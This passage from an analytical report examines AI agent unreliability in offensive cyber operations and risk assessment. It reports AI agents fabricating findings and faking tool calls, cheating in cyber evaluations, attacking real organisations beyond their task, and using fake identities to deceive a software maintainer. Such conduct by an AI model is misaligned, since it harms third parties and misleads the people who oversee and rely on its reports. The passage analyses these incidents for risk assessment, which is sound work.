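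The prime minister's department adds in its review that developers have commercial reasons to move fast, and that regulation should give them equally strong reasons to be safe. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report incidents quickly. Developers sometimes hold back a model voluntarily. According to Smalley and Greig, OpenAI decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it tended to deceive users.

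Demanding aviation-grade proof would in practice ban agents from acting alone, since no test could provide it. But the amount of proof the office needs depends on how strong its limits are. Suppose it will accept an average of $5,000 of damage a year from 10,000 corrections. The highest serious-failure rate it can accept is then $5,000 divided by the product of the number of corrections, the share of failures that nobody catches and the cost of each failure.

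| Reviewer | Cost of a serious failure | Highest acceptable rate | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | 0.001% | 300,000 |
| Catches 90% | $50,000 | 0.01% | 30,000 |
| None | $1,000 | 0.05% | 6,000 |
| Catches 90% | $1,000 | 0.5% | 600 |

The lower cost applies to mistakes that someone finds and reverses within two days. In this example, finding mistakes quickly reduces the required proof by a factor of 50, and a good reviewer reduces it by a factor of 10. The office could realistically run enough trials before letting the agent make corrections if it had both safeguards, but probably not if it had neither.

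The calculation requires an estimate of how much damage a serious failure would do. The office can make one for its own database, where it controls the backups and knows who uses the data. It has no basis for one if the agent also has live access to other organisations' computers, because it doesn't know what the agent might reach or who would notice. I think the office should withhold that access until someone can put a limit on the damage, however well the agent has performed on corrections.

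## What do these failures mean for offensive cyber operations?

The statistics office can keep its agent away from other organisations' computers, but the purpose of an offensive cyber operation is to break into them. An agent that invents results is a poor tool for an attacker. According to the evidence published so far, this unreliability has made fully autonomous attacks harder but hasn't prevented serious harm. It also creates some dangers of its own.

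### Anthropic's account of a 2025 espionage campaign

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to target about 30 organisations. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In a shorter summary, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

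Anthropic also wrote that the model "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". The model claimed to have login details that did not work, and presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers therefore had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The report gives no error rate, so it is unclear how many of the model's claims were false or whether false claims caused any of the failed intrusions. The 80% to 90% figure also measures effort, which Anthropic inferred from the speed, volume and pattern of requests. An agent that made thousands of requests would account for most of the effort by this measure, even if most of those requests led nowhere and people made every important decision.

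Many outsiders doubted Anthropic's account, including its autonomy figure (Ars Technica, *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous*, 2025). Some critics called the report "made up", and others accused Anthropic of exaggerating (BleepingComputer, *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt*, 2025). Security researcher Kevin Beaumont argued that the attackers weren't inventing anything new, and Anthropic acknowledged that they relied mostly on widely available tools. The Stack quoted computer scientist Yann LeCun, who accused the company of using "dubious studies" to scare people into regulating open-source models out of existence.

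LeCun's objection is about Anthropic's motives and doesn't show that any particular claim is false. The report's lack of logs or technical traces that outsiders could check is a bigger problem. The admission that the model fabricated data is probably more credible than the autonomy figure, since a company has little reason to invent a fault in its own product.

### What evaluators reported in 2026

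Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In most of the cyber operations, agents carried out or coordinated attacks instead of only giving advice. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit from them. One person working with agents got into at least 14 of 42 organisations. This time Anthropic published some technical traces, which partly addresses the earlier criticism. But it chose the most notable cases, so they can't be used to estimate how often such operations succeed.

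The cyber section of this report does not repeat the 2025 warning about fabricated data. The omission is weak evidence of improvement, because Anthropic described how much AI helped attackers and did not measure errors. Other findings from 2026 suggest that the problem persists. METR found faked tool calls in transcripts from the attack on Hugging Face, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

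In July, OpenAI reported that in its tests GPT-5.6 Sol could search for software vulnerabilities for days but could not complete an attack on well-defended systems by itself. The main obstacle was poor judgement about which leads deserved more work, which was also a weakness of the agents that wrote the rejected research papers.

By September, OpenAI (2026) had rated its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, as Critical, the highest level of cyber capability in its risk framework. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. The rating reflects what a model can do, so a model rated Critical might still fail often.

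AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a new version of Claude Mythos Preview completed one simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, and another, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. These networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. The success rates are also very uncertain with only ten attempts, since 3 successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

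The same model always succeeded on AISI's six longest self-contained tasks, which each take an expert at least eight hours. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, but AISI had too few long tasks to tell by how much.

### Does unreliability limit misuse?

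These failures probably do limit some kinds of operation. An espionage group needs accurate information, and an agent that invents findings wastes the group's time. OpenAI's July results also suggest that attacks on well-defended systems still needed a skilled person to choose between leads, at least with that model.

But agents that need human direction can still contribute to serious harm. Anthropic found that people had directed every step of several of the most serious intrusions in its 2026 report. If a campaign needs only four to six important human decisions, a risk assessor should assume that someone will make them. The results of much offensive work can also be checked, so unreliability may hold attackers back less than agents' failures on open-ended research suggest.

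Attackers who don't care which organisations they hit lose little when most attempts fail. Anthropic expects cheaper operations to encourage more attempts, including on targets that were not previously worth the effort. As an invented example, suppose attackers make 100 attempts a year and succeed in 20% of them, for 20 victims. If agents halve the success rate but make 1,000 attempts affordable, there are 100 victims, five times as many.

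Any protection from these failures may also be temporary. OpenAI's latest model went from below the Critical level to reaching it in about two months. In July, AISI estimated that the most capable open-weight model was four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for models released in early and mid-2025. Developers can't withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. A weakness in today's best models can therefore reassure us for months at most, and only if somebody keeps testing new ones.

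### When an agent attacks the wrong victim

More capable agents will not necessarily be better at staying within their instructions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models broke into real organisations. Each model was supposed to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

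In one test, the fictional company had the same name as a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, and in all four it continued after recognising that the company was real. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, which went well beyond retrieving a piece of information. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that the model had not targeted, and the model then used the company's login details to get further into its systems.

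Anthropic first considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures. In September it revised that view and reported a fourth incident. It concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. An internal research model had seemed to behave better, because it stopped when it realised that its target was real. But when Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in the same transcript, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

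AISI's *Incident Report* describes a similar problem in July 2026, when agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to deceive its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards, and errors in the instructions made the task look impossible in some runs. The runs were also not fully independent, because some agents found and used what earlier ones had left behind. The rate of 9 in 43 may therefore be very different under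 other conditions.

Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to conduct a cyberattack. That reassurance does not apply to offensive operations, which involve giving the model that instruction. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In AISI's simulations, however, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than earlier OpenAI models to make unsanctioned attacks through software that others rely on.

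Victims may also blame the wrong attacker, or mistake an accident for a deliberate attack. The maintainer in AISI's incident could reasonably have suspected criminals or a hostile state, and would have had little reason to suspect a test by a British government institute. If one country's agent mistakenly damaged a hospital in another, the second country might retaliate. Anthropic says investigators can no longer rely on an operation's sophistication to tell who is behind it, because individuals can now do work that once required a skilled team. An investigator who relied on an agent could make matters worse if the agent drew an unsupported conclusion about who was responsible.

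### Fabricated vulnerability reports

Many software projects invite outsiders to report vulnerabilities, and someone has to check each report. One such project is curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Daniel Stenberg, who leads it, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of the security reports curl had received that year looked like AI-generated junk. Only about 5% of all reports had described a real vulnerability. In January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports.

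If three people each spend an hour on every report and 5% of reports are real, the project spends 60 hours for each real vulnerability, compared with six if half were real. An agent can write a plausible report in minutes, but a reviewer may have to study the code closely to establish that the flaw doesn't exist. Reviewers may also become so used to false reports that they dismiss a real one.

Projects can't ignore AI-written reports, because recent models also find many real flaws. OpenAI's tests suggest that GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, which gives defenders a chance to repair software first. OpenAI warns that this advantage may shrink, and defenders lose some of it when they spend time disproving invented flaws.

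It would help if projects asked for stronger evidence before a person reviews a report. In its own tests, OpenAI treats a program crash as only a lead until there is reproducible evidence of a security problem and a separate check has confirmed it. A similar standard would move some of the work back to the sender, though it might discourage people who have found a real flaw but can't demonstrate it.

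### What risk assessments should count

A risk assessment that treats unreliability as reassuring usually counts only the attacks that succeed. It should also count the damage done by attacks that go wrong:

expected harm = attempts × (success rate × harm per success + accident rate × harm per accident).

Here an accident means unintended damage, which can occur whether or not the attack succeeds. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts, a successful attack costs its victim $1 million, and an accident costs someone $300,000. The table compares two hypothetical agents.

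| | Success rate | Accident rate | Harm from successes | Harm from accidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More reliable agent | 5% | 10% | $50 million | $30 million | $80 million |
| Less reliable agent | 2% | 20% | $20 million | $60 million | $80 million |

The less reliable agent is much worse for the attacker but causes as much total harm as the more reliable one. An assessment that counted only successes would rate it 60% less dangerous. Real accident rates are unknown, so in practice it could cause either more or less harm than the more reliable agent.

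Evidence of unreliability, such as a model's failure to complete an attack on well-defended systems, is still useful in an assessment if the assessor records the model, the test date and how much human help the model had. A test without human help is a poor guide to misuse by people who intend to supervise the agent.

Assessors also need to establish why an attack failed. AISI noted that in several cases the attack nearly succeeded, and the outcome depended on human vigilance. The attempt to add malicious code failed because a maintainer refused it, so that failure doesn't show that the agent was too unreliable to be dangerous.
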